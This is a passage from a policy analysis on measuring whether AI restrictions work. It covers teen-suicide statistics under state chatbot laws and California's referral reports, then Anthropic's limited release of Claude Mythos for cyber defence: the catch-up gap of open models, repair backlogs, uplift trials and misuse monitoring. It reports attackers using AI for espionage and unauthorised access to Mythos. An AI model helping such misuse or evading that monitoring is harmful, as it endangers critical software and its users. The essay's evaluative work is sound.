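| Deaths in each period | Example | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | a small state, one year on each side | 89% |
| 80 | the assumed state, one year on each side | 44% |
| 160 | the same state, two years on each side | 31% |
| 1,600 | ten such states, two years on each side | 10% |

The true thresholds are higher. The formula covers only a before-and-after comparison, and a comparison group adds random variation. With ten comparison states of the same size, the 10% in the last row becomes 14%. Suicide rates also change for local reasons, such as a cluster of deaths, a new crisis service or a recession. If each state's rate drifted by about 10% either way between the two periods, that threshold would rise to about 19%.

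The possible effect is also limited because most teenagers don't use these services. Suppose a tenth of the young people who die by suicide were regular users of companion chatbots. Even if a law halved their risk, total suicides in this age group would fall by only 5%. Detecting that drop with the simple formula would take about 6,300 deaths in each period, or nearly eight years of data from all ten states before the law and as much again after it. By then the comparison states would have passed laws and the chatbots would be very different.

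In some states the share may be even smaller. Kentucky's attorney general, who is suing Character.AI, says that "thousands" of Kentuckians under 18 actively use it, according to Route Fifty's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026). Kentucky has nearly 300,000 people aged 13 to 17, so 5,000 users would be less than 2% of them. Teenagers who turn to a chatbot for comfort may be at higher risk than others, which would raise their share of deaths, but probably not by enough to make the comparison useful.

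A law has therefore not necessarily failed if suicides do not fall, and a 15% fall in one state does not show that it worked. In the assumed state, a 15% fall is 12 deaths, about the difference that chance alone would typically produce between two years. Investigations of individual deaths are more informative about this harm. Coroners and courts can examine a teenager's conversations and judge whether a chatbot made things worse, though this does not show how often it happens.

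### California's referral counts

California's 2025 law, Senate Bill 243, requires companies to file annual reports with the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027. They must report how often they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for responding to suicidal users. The office publishes the data.

The reports will be useful evidence of compliance. If a company with millions of users reports only a few referrals, its detection probably doesn't work. But the first reports will cover 2026, when the law was already in force, so there will be no earlier year to compare them with. A single yearly total also won't separate minors from adults or show whether 30 referrals went to one person or to 30 people.

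A rise in referrals could mean more distress, more users or better detection, so the reports have the same reporting bias as hotline figures. Regulators could correct for some of this bias by testing each chatbot every year with a fixed set of conversations in which a user hints at suicide. Suppose a company makes 600 correct referrals in one year, when tests show that its chatbot catches 60% of such conversations, and 800 the next year, when it catches 90%. The estimated number of such conversations would have fallen by about 11%, from about 1,000 to about 890, even though referrals rose by a third.

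To go further, the state would need the number of active users by age group and the share of referrals that were false alarms. It would also help to know whether people contacted the service they were referred to. Crisis lines could record this by giving each company its own number or link. A separate California law, signed in September 2026, requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to an independent audit, so auditors could perhaps run the tests.

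### Acting before the evidence

JCOTS concedes that there is little scientific evidence that chatbot design causes emotional harm across the population, but still recommends legislation. It argues that research is slower than product releases and that companies hold the data researchers need. It also argues that voluntary commitments mostly failed with social media, and that waiting for proof delayed action for years. Parents and doctors interviewed in *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) made a similar case for acting earlier on AI.

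The suicide calculation strengthens this argument. If no feasible study of state laws could detect even a halving of users' risk, a legislature that waits for such a study will wait indefinitely. A death is also irreversible, whereas a state can repeal a rule that turns out to be useless. But opponents would find it just as hard to show that a law had slightly increased suicides, for example by cutting off teenagers who had nobody else to talk to.

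Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, from a Washington technology think tank, opposes bans for minors, age checks for all users and time limits. She argues that lawmakers are copying measures that did not work for social media and that cut children off from useful tools. The users who described losing a source of comfort give her some support. But she also wants lawmakers to address children's conversations about suicide and to fund more research, so the two sides disagree much less about crisis protocols than about access. A critic quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* objected to age limits on the ground that they give companies no incentive to change a design that also manipulates adults.

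The case for acting early is strongest for duties that impose little burden and leave access intact, such as crisis referrals. It is weaker for full bans, which are sure to impose a loss on many teenagers but may bring no benefit. The case is also stronger when the legislature will find out later if it was wrong.

JCOTS recommends that Virginia review its law after one year, using the risk assessments, incident reports and complaints that the law would require. A year is long enough to judge compliance, and perhaps changes in use, but too short to judge effects on distress. A legislature could instead set several review dates and state in advance which results at each date would lead it to tighten, change or repeal the rule. It should also name the outcomes it will judge the rule by, which South Korea's gaming curfew law did not do.

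Lawmakers could also make the rules easier to evaluate. California requires a break reminder for minors every three hours, and JCOTS suggests one every two hours for all users. A state could require companies to assign each account to one of these intervals at random and report the time spent under each. Because companies have millions of users, this would clearly show within weeks how the interval affects time spent. Random assignment would not work for a ban, since teenagers who lost access could borrow a friend's account, but many of the duties in these laws are adjustable settings like the break reminder.

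The proposed federal SAFE BOTs Act would commission a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health. It would also stop states from legislating on the same matters, which would remove the differences between state laws that the study could use.

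## Restricted release of the most capable AI models

Teenage suicides are too few to show whether one state's chatbot law works, but some occur every year. Other restrictions aim to prevent disasters that might happen once in decades or never, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a country's hospitals. Anthropic's limited release of its Claude Mythos models in 2026 is a good example of such a restriction, because the company publicly explained who got access and why.

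### Who got access, and why

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It did not offer the model to the public, but gave access for defensive work to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

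In June, Anthropic forecast that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. It wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before that happened. Whether the restriction worked therefore depends on how much later attackers got this ability than defenders did, and how much defenders repaired in between.

The restriction changed within weeks. Verdict reported that in June Anthropic put Fable 5 on public sale and kept a variant, Mythos 5, for selected cyber defenders, infrastructure providers and biology researchers. Since then the restriction has mainly withheld what Fable's safeguards block, which complicates the choice of counterfactual. An evaluator who imagines a public release in April without safeguards will credit the restriction with a much larger effect than one who imagines a release with safeguards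 like Fable's.

### Why a quiet year proves little

Suppose that, without the restriction, someone would gravely misuse the model once every 20 years on average. If the restriction does nothing, the chance of a year without grave misuse is still 95%. If it prevents all such misuse, a quiet year is certain. A quiet year is therefore about 1.05 times (1 ÷ 0.95) as likely under a perfect restriction as under a useless one. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should raise their confidence that the restriction is perfect from 50% to about 51%.

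| Quiet years in a row | Factor in favour of a perfect restriction | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 51% |
| 5 | 1.3 | 56% |
| 20 | 2.8 | 74% |
| 59 | about 20 | 95% |

These figures are upper limits. If the restriction only halves the risk, a quiet year favours it by a factor of about 1.03.

People would also see a quiet year if the model had never been very dangerous. A sceptic who thinks Anthropic exaggerated the threat and a supporter who thinks the restriction averted it would both expect a quiet year, so it can't settle their argument.

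A year without harm is more informative when the harm would otherwise be frequent. If attackers would otherwise use the model for ten serious break-ins a year, a year with none would be strong evidence that something had stopped them. But victims can take months to notice an intrusion and may never learn which AI model the attacker used. Evidence that accumulates faster and is more directly tied to the restriction is more useful to an evaluator.

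### What a trial can show

One approach is to give some people the model, withhold it from others and compare what they achieve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) did this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 77 could use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. The researchers used models without the usual safety filters, which is the right test for judging a restriction because it shows what an unprotected model adds.

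The main test was whether participants completed three tasks that together stand in for the core of making a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that could easily be chance. The people with AI got further on average. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others.

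A restriction on AI can prevent only the successes that AI adds. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. If that is right, 100 successes with AI would have been about 70 without it, so a perfect bar on AI would prevent about 30% of successes among people who try. The estimate's range is 0.74 to 2.62. At the top of that range, a perfect bar would prevent about 62% of successes, and at the bottom, novices would do better without AI.

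Only nine people completed the main test, far fewer than the researchers had planned for, so the trial had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A result of "no significant difference" therefore does not mean that a restriction has no value.

The result is even weaker evidence about Mythos. Participants finished in August 2025, the paper appeared in February 2026, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview seven weeks later. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. The trial also compared AI with no AI, whereas people without access to Mythos still have other chatbots. A trial to assess the Mythos restriction should give the comparison group the best public model. The participants were mostly undergraduates, who may gain more or less from AI than a trained person with bad intentions.

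A trial of this size cannot measure the risk of rare disasters. If AI raised a determined person's chance of causing one from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, a trial of 153 participants would almost certainly not detect this tenfold increase.

A trial would be easier to run with defenders. Anthropic could not admit every organisation at once, so it could have randomly chosen the order in which the 150 newcomers got access. Comparing how many serious flaws the early and late groups repaired would have given a fair estimate of how much the model helped defenders.

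### How long the delay lasts

The delay ends, at the latest, when someone publishes an open-weight model of similar ability, which anyone can download and run. Developers cannot monitor or withdraw such a model once people have copies, and users can remove its safeguards.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this gap in mid-2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on tests of single skills. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, also judged GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity ability. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

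Two other sources have more recent estimates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives figures for both general and cybersecurity ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) covers only general ability. It found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, matched a closed model released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared.

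| Estimate | Ability compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | single cybersecurity skills | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | simulated attacks on whole networks | nearly 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | general | 2 months at release, 3 months by 3 December |

The cybersecurity figures are the relevant ones for Mythos, but even they may not apply. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict how soon open models will match the sudden jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. Epoch AI placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on cybersecurity tests. If open models catch up at their usual speed, they should match it within about seven months of April, by early November. If they instead stay six or seven months behind the trend, they will not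 match it until about May or June 2027.

The evidence so far favours the slower path, at least for complete attacks. In a simulated 32-step attack, the open-weight model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best US models reached step 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11. The head start in finding flaws may have lasted only about ten weeks, since Sivesind (2026) reported in *Alert* that GLM-5.2 was already as good as Mythos at spotting them.

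The gap also differs from the restriction's effect. If a rival sells an equally capable model with weak safeguards, the delay ends that day, even if open models are still behind. But AI companies can train models on the output of a competitor's public model, so withholding Mythos may have slowed its imitators. Nobody can measure that slowdown directly, because nobody has seen how fast they would have copied a public Mythos.

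### What defenders did with the delay

A delay is useful only if defenders repair flaws in the meantime. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, which is often maintained by volunteers. Each update to the page replaces the earlier figures, but Coopersmith (2026) quoted the May figures in a mailing-list message, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, the day after the page went up.

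| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported, not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over these five months Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers repaired about three. The backlog of reported flaws tripled, even though the share repaired doubled. Anthropic's models had also flagged nearly 38,000 possible flaws in total, most of them still unchecked. Anthropic may be undercounting repairs, because maintainers do not always announce them. In May it acknowledged that repairs were also low because maintainers were overloaded, and that some had asked it to slow down.

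Companies that fix their own code did better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Some of that increase may be because Mozilla searched harder. Business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. This suggests that people to make repairs were scarcer than models able to find flaws, so early access to a stronger model improved safety less than one would expect from the number of flaws found.

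*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's summary figures with its public ledger of individual findings in September. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. The summary counted 421 repairs, while the ledger counted 202. Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that more than nine in ten findings are real, but that rate covers only findings that outside firms had checked. By November, Anthropic had sent 63% of its reports without that check.

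He also found that maintainers had repaired 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. The head start did not contribute to those repairs, so they are rare direct evidence of what would have happened without it.

A fix also doesn't protect users until they install it. In October, Epoch AI reported that an open model could exploit Firefox flaws whose fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

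A better measure would combine repairs with the gap between Mythos and open models. When an open model catches up, researchers could run it on software as it stood in April and see which of the flaws found by Mythos it also finds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it finds 400 of 1,000, and that users had already installed repairs for 300 of those. If 50 of the 300 would have been repaired anyway, the head start led to 250 repairs in time, and 100 flaws were still open. Anthropic has the list of flaws for this test and could let an outside laboratory run it.

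### Banned accounts and attempted misuse

Companies that run AI models can also see attempts to misuse them, which are far more common than disasters. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Anthropic disclosed in late 2025 that an attacker had used Claude to automate 80 to 90% of the work in an espionage campaign. That was before Mythos Preview came out, so it isn't evidence of how well the restriction works, but it supports the reason for having one because it shows that capable attackers want these tools.

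The number of accounts a company closes has the same reporting bias as hotline figures. For a restricted model, a count of zero is ambiguous, because vetting may have kept attackers out or monitoring may have missed them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, but lets some security customers keep an existing exemption from data retention. The exemption leaves less to examine if something later looks wrong.

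It would be more useful to know how many applicants Anthropic turned away and why, and how often someone outside the programme got in. According to a headline on the aggregator Feedbagel, unauthorised users reached Mythos. If that is right, the restriction failed at the access link of the chain at least once, though the headline does not show what those users did or how long they had access.

### Judging by reasons known in advance

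Supporters of restricted release can reply that nobody should expect proof of this kind, because decisions about rare disasters have to rest on what people knew when they made them. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion and has a 1-in-20 chance of happening each year, and the restriction halves that chance. The restriction then saves $2.5 billion a year on average. It is worthwhile if it costs less than that, including the value of the repairs and research that people without access could not do. A year without a disaster does not change this calculation.

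The logic is sound, but the answer depends entirely on numbers that nobody has measured. Forecasts are an unreliable substitute for measurement. Before the biology trial, experts and skilled forecasters expected 12% of people without AI and 27% of those with it to complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it, so the forecasters overestimated both how easy the tasks were and how much AI would help. Their error is a reason to test forecasts about Mythos, though it does not show that those forecasts are wrong.

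The company making the forecast also stands to benefit from it. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the limited release "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. The evidence on finding flaws is mixed, as the GLM-5.2 result suggests. AISI's tests, which Anthropic did not run, support the company's claim of an exceptional jump in the ability to carry out attacks. Schneier's objection that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it is stronger.

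Reasons known in advance are most useful when written down in a form others can check. Anthropic did this for the length of the delay, with its forecast of 6 to 12 months, but was vaguer about when the restriction should end. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release, yet it put Fable 5 on sale the same month. Without a threshold published beforehand, outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards were nearly ready or the standard slipped.

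### What outside access would add

Independent researchers with access to the company's records could learn more than its published totals show. They could sample blocked requests to see what people were trying to do, check how many vetted users behaved suspiciously, and compare organisations that barely passed the vetting with those that barely failed. They could also study the period after the June launch when the US government used export controls to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. If those organisations found and repaired fewer flaws during the suspension than before and after it, that would help show how much the model helped them, much as the suspension of ChatGPT in Italy did for programmers.

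Some of these records would help attackers if they became public, so researchers would have to examine them under confidentiality. Anthropic already uses one method that makes secret records checkable later. For each flaw in its ledger, it publishes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the flaw's description. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw but lets anyone confirm later that the description has not changed. The dates are less secure, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared. A company could publish hashes of its counts of blocked requests and closed accounts every month, and lodge them with an outside body on the same day. It could then not revise the figures undetected after a disaster, or after many years without one.
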